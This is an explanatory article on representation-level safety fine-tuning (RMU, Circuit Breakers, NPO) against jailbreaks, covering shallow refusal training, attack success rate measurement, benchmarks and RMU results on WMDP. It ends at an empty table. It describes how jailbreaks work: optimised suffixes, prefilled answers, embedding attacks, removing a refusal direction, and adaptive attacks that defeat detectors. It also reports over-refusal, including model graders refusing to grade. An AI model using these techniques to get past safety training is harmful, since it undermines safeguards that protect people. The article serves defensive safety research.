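# Representation-level safety fine-tuning against jailbreaks: how Circuit Breakers, RMU and NPO work and where each fails

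## Background: refusal training, jailbreaks and a model's internal representations

Representation-level safety fine-tuning is a family of methods for making large language models harder to misuse. Developers train a finished model a little further, with a loss (the quantity that training reduces) that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. The methods are a defence against jailbreaks, which are inputs or manipulations that get a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) appeared in March 2024 and Circuit Breakers in June 2024. Both act on representations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), from April 2024, acts on output probabilities rather than representations, but it is the standard comparison for the other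 two. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, for example, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with all three methods.

Most of the evidence comes from open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Yousefpour and colleagues caution that nobody had yet tested their findings on much larger proprietary models.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. After the first token, the model's input therefore includes its own earlier output.

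At each step, the model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. Both parts add their result to a running vector, the residual stream. An activation, or representation, is the content of that stream for one token at one layer. In Llama 3 8B, a model often used in this literature, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and there are 32 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary entry and rescales the scores into probabilities.

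Researchers can partly read these vectors. They usually average the activations over a batch of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and builds on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found such a direction for refusal. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

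To control how far training moves a model, the defences rely on a few standard measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the vectors point in almost the same direction. A value of 0 means the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles.

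Euclidean distance, also called L2 distance, is the straight-line distance ‖a − b‖ between vectors a and b. Between (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine similarity of that pair is 1, because the second vector is twice the first. A change can therefore move a vector a large Euclidean distance while its cosine similarity to the original stays at 1.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, such as two models' predictions for the next token:

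KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and model P assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while model Q assigns them 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. Swapping P and Q here gives 0.51.

### Refusal training and why it is shallow

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide the training of a language model into stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives the model its abilities, and instruction fine-tuning makes those abilities available to anyone who can phrase a request. Neither stage restricts what people may ask for, so developers add safety fine-tuning. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they pair each harmful prompt x with a written refusal r and raise the probability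 of every refusal token, given the prompt and the refusal so far:

L_SFT = − Σ log p(next token of r | x, earlier tokens of r)

Other developers train on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that people would prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer, measuring both against a copy of the model from before this training.

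A safety-trained model can usually still write the harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, attributed this to safety training mainly changing the opening words of a reply. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the replies of the base model, which had no safety training, with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Changing the first few words is therefore nearly enough to make an unsafe model look safe, and safety training seems to do little more than that. The researchers also computed the KL divergence between safety-trained and base models along the text of harmful answers, and found that most of the difference fell on the first few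 tokens. After those tokens, the two models continued the harmful text in much the same way.

Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a response that a judge counts as harmful compliance. The judge may be a classifier, another language model or a person. Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let safety-trained models continue from there. As they supplied more tokens, the ASR rose from near zero to over 50%. Six fine-tuning updates on a set of 100 harmful examples also raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

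Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly affects the first words of a reply because people who write model refusals do not write answers that begin harmfully and then break off. Under RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. Once a reply has started as a refusal, even the base model gives high probability to the rest of it, and training on tokens that are already probable changes the model little. The slope of the SFT loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The slope's size is 0.95 at p = 0.05 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so nearly all the learning happens on the first words. Their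 proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain, but the measured probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B settled nearer to 0.5, which supports a milder version of the effect.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow alignment as a known property of current models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models and settings, but does not establish that training after pre-training changes only style. Shallow alignment is also not inevitable. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, it became more robust to several common attacks.

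Jain and colleagues studied the same weakness by examining activations. They trained small models on an artificial language in which they could control what counted as unsafe, and ran parallel checks on Llama models. Safety fine-tuning made a small change to the MLP weights that mainly affected how the models processed unsafe inputs. Jailbreak inputs produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so the change had little effect on them.

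In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal, and an undisguised harmful prompt activated both. Successful jailbreaks suppressed one or both. Prompts that assign the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal high, while prompts reworded by another language model did the opposite. Requests written as computer code suppressed both. When the researchers averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the persona and reworded prompts and more weakly for the code, but too late to turn the answer into a refusal.

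### Attack classes and the access they need

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only inputs and outputs, though they may practise on a stand-in model. A white-box attacker also has the target model's weights and gradients. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it.

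| Attack class | What the attacker does | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for the harmful content without disguise | Black-box |
| Hand-written jailbreak | Puts the request into a template that people have devised, such as a role-play | Black-box |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR, TAP) | Has a second language model reword the request repeatedly in response to the target's replies | Black-box |
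| Optimised suffix (GCG) | Uses gradients to find a string that, added to the request, makes a compliant opening more probable | White-box |
| Prefilled answer | Writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue | White-box |
| Embedding attack | Optimises the continuous input vectors directly, with no readable text behind them | White-box |
| Attack on activations | Adds or subtracts a direction, such as the one for refusal, while the model runs | White-box |
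| Multi-turn conversation | Approaches the harmful request gradually over several exchanges | Black-box |

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) follows several lines of rewording at once and drops those that go off topic. With one line and no dropping, it reduces to PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), according to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025). A suffix that GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) finds on one model sometimes works on another, so an attacker may be able to use it against a model whose weights they do not have.

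Prefilling is hard to classify as white-box or black-box. It needs no gradients, only control over the start of the answer, which some commercial services have offered their customers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call it a system-level attack. Xu and colleagues exclude it from their tests because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. The table follows Yousefpour and colleagues, who count it as white-box. This classification affects any average over white-box attacks, since prefilling is among the most effective attacks on ordinary refusal training. Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 84.9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 12.4% for direct requests.

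Embedding attacks are at the far end of the scale. Zou and colleagues call them an unrealistically strong threat for language models and use them to represent the worst an attacker could do. An attack from any class can also be adaptive, meaning the attacker designed or tuned it against the particular defence in place.

### Why training against one attack may not protect against another

Adversarial training is an obvious response to a known attack. It generates the attack during training and teaches the model to refuse it. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours with a common set of attacks, applied this approach to GCG in a method called R2D2. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and continues optimising them against the model as it changes. One term in the loss lowers the probability of the compliant opening that GCG targets, another raises the probability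 of a fixed refusal, and a third uses ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The closest comparison is Zephyr 7B, which comes from the same Mistral base model without the adversarial training.

| Attack | ASR, Zephyr 7B | ASR, with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Protection against GCG carried over to hand-written templates but barely to PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are fluent prose, unlike GCG's optimised suffixes. The HarmBench team concluded that developers may need to train against several dissimilar attacks at once. Such training would still leave out attacks invented later. Zou and colleagues later tested R2D2 on two attacks that bypass the wording of the prompt. Prefilling succeeded 46.9% of the time and an embedding attack 46.3%.

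Zou and colleagues argue against defending the input side, because the prompts that might elicit a harmful answer are endless, while the harmful answers themselves form a more bounded set. A defence that disrupts the internal states behind a harmful answer need not anticipate the prompt, provided those states are the same whichever prompt led to the answer. Measurements by Chua and colleagues support this assumption for persona prompts and reworded prompts, whose answers produced activations close to those of ordinary harmful answers. The support is weaker for requests disguised as code, whose answers produced activations in a separate region.

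### The loss that the defences share

As researchers usually apply them, RMU, NPO and Circuit Breakers all minimise a loss of the same form:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

Training computes L_forget on the forget set, which contains harmful or hazardous examples whose outputs or representations the developers want to disrupt. Zou and colleagues call theirs the circuit breaker set. L_retain is computed on the retain set, which contains harmless examples on which the model should not change. As a baseline, developers keep a reference model, a frozen copy from before the defensive training. In each update, they run both models on the same examples, compute the two terms, and adjust the weights of the trainable copy to lower their sum.

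The weight λ on the retain term determines which trade-offs between the forget and retain terms lower the total loss. Suppose the forget term is 0.8 and the retain term is 0.1, and an adjustment would cut the forget term to 0.5 but raise the retain term to 0.3. The adjustment lowers the total from 0.9 to 0.8 if λ = 1, but raises it from 1.3 to 2.0 if λ = 5. Implementations weight the terms differently. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses weights α and 1 − α, whereas Zou and colleagues shift weight from the forget term to the retain term as training proceeds.

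The methods differ in what their forget and retain terms measure. RMU's forget term pushes activations towards a fixed random vector, while Circuit Breakers' forget term uses cosine similarity to turn them away from their original direction. Both methods use a retain term that measures the distance between the activations of the fine-tuned and reference models. NPO's forget term lowers the probability of harmful answers relative to the reference model, without specifying how the activations should change. Methods that work on outputs usually compute the retain term on outputs too. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives KL divergence and squared error between the models' output log-probabilities as the options.

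Updating every weight of a model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Yousefpour and colleagues used, LoRA adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

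The choice of examples matters as much as the formula, because neither term directly constrains the model on text unlike the examples in both sets. A harmless question that sounds dangerous may be closer to the forget set than to ordinary conversation, so Zou and colleagues put XSTest, a collection of such questions, into their retain set.

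## How attack success rate is measured

To compare defences, researchers run the same attacks on each model and count how often they succeed. *HarmBench* defines the attack success rate for one harmful behaviour as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour the attacker wants, x₁ to x_N are the N prompts that the attack produces for it, and f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt i. The judge, c, returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

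This formula counts attempts, but someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack makes five attempts at each of 100 requests. It succeeds all five times on 10 requests, once on 30 requests and never on the other 60. That makes 50 + 30 = 80 successes in 500 attempts, an ASR of 16% per attempt. But the attacker has harmful answers to 40 of the 100 requests, an ASR of 40% per request. The per-request ASR depends on how the successes are spread across requests. The same 80 successes would give 16% if they all fell on 16 requests, and 80% if each fell on a different request.

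The results of some attacks vary a lot between attempts. Xu and colleagues generated ten attack prompts for each of 12 harmful questions and computed the standard deviation of the outcomes for each question. This is 0 if all ten attempts end the same way and 0.5 if half succeed. The standard deviation averaged 0.31 for PAIR but only 0.03 for an attack guided by the model's output probabilities. Measuring success from a single attempt per request is therefore much less reliable for PAIR than for the other attack.

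The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, even when the model always picks the most probable next token, as in the HarmBench procedure. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reran 700 prompts this way, and 6.3% of the answers changed. When two tokens were almost equally probable, the choice between them depended on how the software had grouped the prompts for processing.

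Some papers instead report the relative reduction in ASR, (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before. A fall from 60% to 6% and a fall from 10% to 1% are both 90% reductions, so the relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting ASR.

### The benchmarks and their judges

Most tests of these defences use the same benchmarks. The table includes the judges from Yousefpour and colleagues' 2025 comparison of RMU, NPO and Circuit Breakers, because they sometimes differ from the benchmarks' original judges.

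| Benchmark | Contents | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 text behaviours and 110 that involve an image | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B; a separate matching test for copyrighted text |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden questions in six categories | Language model with a scoring rubric, or a small model trained on its scores |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompt–answer pairs, both harmful and harmless | Human labels originally; HarmBench classifier in the 2025 comparison |
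| DAN | 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 131 online communities, combined with harmful questions | ChatGLM originally; HarmBench classifier in the 2025 comparison |
| TrustLLM-Jailbreak | Prompts from 13 kinds of jailbreak | GPT-4 in the 2025 comparison |
| PAP | Harmful requests that a language model has reworded to be persuasive | GPT-4 originally; HarmBench classifier in the 2025 comparison |

The HarmBench classifier counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker asked. Code with errors in it counts, while a vague or very short answer does not. This rule separates willingness from ability, so a weak model does not look safe merely because it writes bad code. *HarmBench* reports that the classifier matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for searching for refusal phrases, a common method in earlier work. The attack success rate from phrase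 matching also changed by up to 30% with the length of the answers, so the benchmark fixes the length at 512 tokens.

StrongREJECT measures how useful an answer would be to the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, chose questions with checkable answers that a person with internet access could research within an hour. A language model records whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

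score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets a score of (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal gets 0. The average of these scores is not an attack success rate, because two half-useful answers count the same as one fully useful answer and one refusal.

To test the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from four models on a similar scale. Phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and an earlier GPT-4 judge by 0.21. The StrongREJECT rubric and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average despite their different criteria, so replacing phrase matching matters more than choosing between these two. However, none of the four models had a representation-level defence. Such defences can produce broken text that looks harmful but is useless, and a judge may misrate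 it.

WildGuardTest began as a test for moderation software, which screens prompts and answers. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label whether each prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.72 for refusals but only 0.50 for harmful answers. So even people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, which is what an ASR is supposed to count. Yousefpour and colleagues used the benchmark as a jailbreak test, giving its 749 harmful requests, some direct and some disguised, to the models they were studying. They also used 320 requests from HarmBench, without disguising them.

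Changing the judge can change the measured ASR as much as changing the defence. ChatGLM, the original judge for DAN, agreed with human labels only 64% of the time in HarmBench's comparison, so DAN scores from different papers may not be comparable. Xu and colleagues compared ASRs from several automated judges with the ASR from human labels. The difference was 0.34 percentage points for a panel of language models, 8.33 for the moderation model LlamaGuard, and 11.66 for a single model that gave a yes-or-no verdict. The panel was the most accurate but used about 18 times as many tokens as LlamaGuard. Some errors occurred because the judges treated words such as "sure" as a sign of compliance.

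### Tests for over-refusal and lost ability

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so researchers also count how many harmless requests a model answers. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so a judge that looks only for harm cannot tell them apart and refusals have to be detected separately. On answers to XSTest questions, GPT-4 detected refusals with an F1 score of 98.1, compared with 71.0 for a list of refusal phrases. The F1 score combines missed refusals and false alarms into one figure out of 100.

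XSTest includes harmless requests that might sound dangerous for several reasons, including words with two meanings and figurative language. Yousefpour and colleagues used 450 of its requests and had GPT-4 judge whether the model complied. They did the same with WildJailbreak-Benign, whose requests are harmless but worded like jailbreaks. They say it has 210 requests, but their scores are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250. On both tests, a higher compliance rate is better, unlike with ASR.

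OR-Bench is another source of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed added a sample of 400 of these because their other harmless prompts were all counterparts of harmful ones, and a defence might treat those differently from other requests.

MMLU and MT-Bench are the two most common tests of general ability. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and is scored by the percentage correct. In MT-Bench, the model writes answers, which GPT-4 scores out of 10. The two scores can diverge, since a model may still pick the right option after training has damaged its longer answers. Neither test is designed to cover harmless requests that resemble the forget set, where a representation-level defence is most likely to trigger by mistake. Some later papers therefore also report a Benign Garble Rate, the share of responses to harmless requests that are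 degenerate text.

### Why a low ASR can mislead

Most attacks have settings, and papers often report results for only one combination of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested how much this leaves out. They ran PAIR in nine configurations, and an attack that writes the request in a cipher in 36, on the same 100 HarmBench requests. Besides the mean and best ASR, they computed the union coverage:

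union coverage = requests on which at least one configuration succeeds / all requests

| Attack | Model | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Cipher | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Cipher | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Cipher | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded, exceeded the best single result by 18 to 33 percentage points because different configurations succeeded on different requests. Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly robust at 17%, but an attacker who tried all 36 cipher configurations would get harmful answers to 43% of the requests.

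The best ASR can also overstate what an attack typically achieves. Maple and colleagues measure this with variant sensitivity, defined as (best − mean) / best. For PAIR on Mistral-7B it is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.42. For the cipher attack it is at least 0.80 on every model, so a test of one randomly chosen configuration would probably make the attack look weak. A low ASR from such a test reflects the configuration more than the defence.

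Union coverage can only rise as configurations are added, so the judge's false positives accumulate. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers at random, 36 attempts would produce at least one false success on about 30% of requests. That probably explains little of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, because the judge found no successes in 24 of the 36 configurations and so did not flag failed attempts at random. Still, two union coverage figures are comparable only if they come from the same set of configurations. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

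Language models that judge harmful answers have also had safety training, and they sometimes refuse to grade. Alotaibi and Ahmed found such refusals for 240 of 8,003 answers (3%) while testing seven safeguards, such as input filters and a separate moderation model, mainly on Vicuna-7B. Most of the refusals (197) came under the strongest attack, and a second grader judged 152 of those 197 answers to be harmful.

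Counting the grader's refusals as safe answers would have understated the ASR by 7 to 9 percentage points for every defence except the moderation model, which blocked nearly every prompt and left the grader little to refuse. For the undefended model under the strongest attack, the ASR would have been 66% instead of 74%. This error makes defences look better than they are, because the grader is most likely to refuse when the attack has worked. Researchers can avoid it by reporting the grader's refusals separately and sending the ungraded answers to another grader.

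The grades that remain are also noisy. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same answer to the same grader twice, the verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the grades and judged 494 harmful, while the automated graders marked 402 as harmful. The sample deliberately included the hardest cases, and the labels reflect one person's judgement. Using these labels raised each defence's ASR by 0 to 6 points. Noise of this size does not affect the gap between 74% for the undefended model and 3% with the moderation model, but it could reverse the order of two defences a few points apart.

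### What "unseen attack" can mean

Papers often report that a defence works against unseen attacks. In the weakest version of this claim, only the prompts are new. For example, Yousefpour and colleagues call WildGuardTest in-distribution, meaning similar to the training data, because they trained on its companion set, but the test prompts were still new to the model. A low ASR on WildGuardTest shows that the model learned more than the exact wording of its training examples.

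A harder test uses a new attack method. Yousefpour and colleagues call their other seven tests out-of-distribution because the prompts or the methods did not appear in training. But it can be hard to establish how new a method is. Their training data included disguised prompts that Rao and colleagues had built from tactics found in real conversations with chatbots. The DAN prompts also came from users, so they may share tactics with the training data even where the wording differs.

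Attack success rate can change completely when the attack method is substantially different. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It stopped all 100 prompts with an optimised suffix but none of the 100 written in fluent sentences.

An attack can also be unseen because it needs a kind of access that the defence's training did not cover. A defence trained on text prompts may never have been exposed to prefilling or embedding attacks. R2D2, which was trained against GCG, stopped only about half of prefilling attacks. The 2025 comparison uses GCG, prefilling and embedding attacks to test this kind of generalisation, which an average over black-box benchmarks alone does not measure.

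The hardest test is an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence. Running GCG on the defended model is only a partial test, because GCG still aims for a compliant opening regardless of where the defence is weak. JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from a model's activations, had a reported ASR of 0% in some settings on Llama-3-8B, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports an ASR of up to 53.4% against its detector with an adaptive attack.

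An adaptive test still covers only the attack the researchers chose. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, one adaptive attack reached an ASR of 3% against the moderation model. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, reached 19% with one thirtieth of the search budget.

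## RMU: pushing activations on hazardous text towards a random vector (March 2024)

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a successful jailbreak can still reach it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed RMU to remove this knowledge, so that even a jailbroken model would have little dangerous information to give. They intended it for companies that keep their model's weights private. Such a company would remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge before offering the model to the public, and could give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original.

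Other researchers later trained models with RMU on general harmful requests and tested it as a jailbreak defence. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used methods for unlearning, its original purpose.

### WMDP: a test of hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, borders on or forms part of something dangerous, and removed any that were too sensitive to publish. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, though a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working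 plan.

Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, using 122 biology questions that the experts had removed as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning.

RMU trains on a forget set of documents, not on the test questions. For biology, these are research papers, including those the question writers used. For cybersecurity, they are passages from GitHub that a language model rated as detailed material on attacks. The biology score therefore shows whether unlearning a set of papers carries over to questions about them, an easier task than forgetting dangerous biology in general. Li and colleagues did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's other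 abilities.

### The loss

Both terms of RMU's loss use activations from one chosen layer:

L = mean_F ‖h − c·u‖² + α · mean_R ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the activation that the model in training computes for a token, and h₀ is the frozen reference model's activation for the same token. The first mean is over tokens in the forget set and the second over tokens in the retain set. The vector u has length 1, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain term.

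Before training, developers choose u once by drawing each entry at random between 0 and 1, then rescaling the vector to length 1. Every forget-set token therefore has the same target. Because all its entries are non-negative, u is not drawn evenly from all directions. In thousands of dimensions, two vectors chosen this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, whereas two drawn evenly would be almost orthogonal.

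Suppose activations have only two entries. A token from a hazardous text has the activation (3, 4), u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 20. The target is then 20 × (0.8, 0.6) = (16, 12), and the token's forget loss at the start of training is

(3 − 16)² + (4 − 12)² = 169 + 64 = 233

If training moves the activation halfway to the target, to (9.5, 8), the loss falls to 6.5² + 4² = 58.25, a quarter of its starting value. If the same weight changes also move a harmless token's activation from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.1), the squared distance is only 0.02, but multiplying it by α = 1,200, the value used for Zephyr-7B, adds 24 to the loss.

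RMU updates only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. Li and colleagues expected the model's knowledge to be in the MLPs. Updating only three layers saves memory, which helped them apply the method to a 34-billion-parameter model. They chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B. They set c to 6.5 for Zephyr and to 300 for the other two.

The first version of the method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), was designed to make the model's activations resemble those of a novice. It took the activations for a prompt describing the model as a novice on a topic and subtracted those for a prompt describing it as an expert, which gave a direction to push towards. Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and that the direction contributed little. Li and colleagues switched to random vectors of the same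 length and got the same performance.

The direction can still affect other behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* replaced u with a vector associated with truthfulness, and the models still lost hazardous knowledge but also scored higher on a test of truthful answers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the random direction as non-selective and proposes a target that gives more weight to the features most important to the forget set.

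### Why the model can no longer answer

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the model's confidence in each token. It begins with an idealised case in which RMU has worked almost perfectly, so every token in a hazardous text has the activation c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. The activation, which would ordinarily carry information about the question, is then nearly the same for every hazardous question.

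Let g stand for all the layers after the chosen one, and W for the matrix that converts the final vector into a score for each vocabulary entry. If ε is small, the scores are approximately

W g(c·u + ε) ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

where J describes how the output of g responds to small changes in its input. The first part is the same for every hazardous question and the second is noise, so neither helps the model choose the right answer. This conclusion depends on ε being random. In a real model, ε may still carry information about the question.

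The target's length adds to the disruption. Models such as Zephyr rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. If the part of the activation along u is 20 times as long as everything else, the rest of the information makes up only about a twentieth of the rescaled vector's length. The later layers learned to process ordinary activations, and RMU does not retrain them to handle these.

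To test their account, Dang and colleagues had Zephyr-7B generate answers to 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest vocabulary score at each token. After RMU, these scores were generally lower and less spread out. They interpret this as lower confidence, which would fit the model's wrong or nonsensical answers. This evidence is indirect. Adding the same amount to every vocabulary score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a lower top score does not necessarily mean a less confident prediction. Their mathematics also suggests that the scores should become more random, which the narrower spread does not directly support.

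Shkabrii and colleagues focus instead on how the shared target removes differences between tokens. If m is the mean activation over the forget set, the forget term is exactly

‖m − c·u‖² + mean_F ‖h − m‖²

The first part measures how far the mean is from the target, and the second measures how far the activations spread around their mean. Suppose the target is (16, 12) and two tokens have the activations (14, 12) and (18, 12). Their mean is on the target, but the forget term is still 4. It reaches zero only when the two activations are identical, and then the later layers cannot distinguish the tokens, even if they concern different facts.

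### Adaptive RMU

How well RMU works depends on whether c suits the layer. Dang and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B at each layer from the third to the last, keeping c at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 but was much less effective from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, the forget-set activations started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it. In the later layers they were already longer than 6.5, and training neither changed their length nor properly reduced the forget loss. Later layers were also less sensitive to noise, so it takes a larger disturbance to disrupt them.

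Raising c everywhere is not a good solution. In the same experiments, larger values reduced WMDP accuracy faster but also caused a significant drop on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Adaptive RMU therefore scales the target to the original activation:

target = β ‖h₀‖ u

An original activation of (3, 4) has length 5. With β = 5, the value in the reported results, its target is 25u, or (20, 15) in the earlier example. An activation ten times as long would get a target ten times as long.

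Compared with standard RMU, the adaptive version lowered average WMDP-Bio accuracy by a further 13.1% at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6% at layers 11 to 31. The improvement was smaller at layer 7, where standard RMU already worked well. WMDP-Bio accuracy there fell from 28.8% to 23.7%, about the level of guessing, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 56.8% to 55.0%. Developers still have to find β by trial and error, but they no longer need a separate search for c at every layer.

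### What RMU removed in 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open chat models. The table gives the scores before and after unlearning both biology and cybersecurity. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the others are percentages.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
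| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU reduced Zephyr's score on WMDP-Bio from 63.7% to 31.2%, where chance is 25%, and lowered its MMLU score by one point. Zephyr's score on the chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8%. Li and colleagues also tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr. Of these, SCRUB reduced the WMDP-Bio score the most, but only to 43.8%, and it lowered MMLU to 51.2%.

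These were strong results for early 2024, but the models are far weaker than today's. The scores also measure multiple-choice accuracy rather than attack success rate. A model might fail the questions and still write something useful to an attacker, or answer them correctly but refuse to help.

### The loss of related knowledge

The MMLU average fell only slightly, but scores fell sharply in the subjects closest to the forget set. Zephyr's virology score, for example, dropped by 26.5 points. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, that drop would lower the average by less than half a point.

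| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
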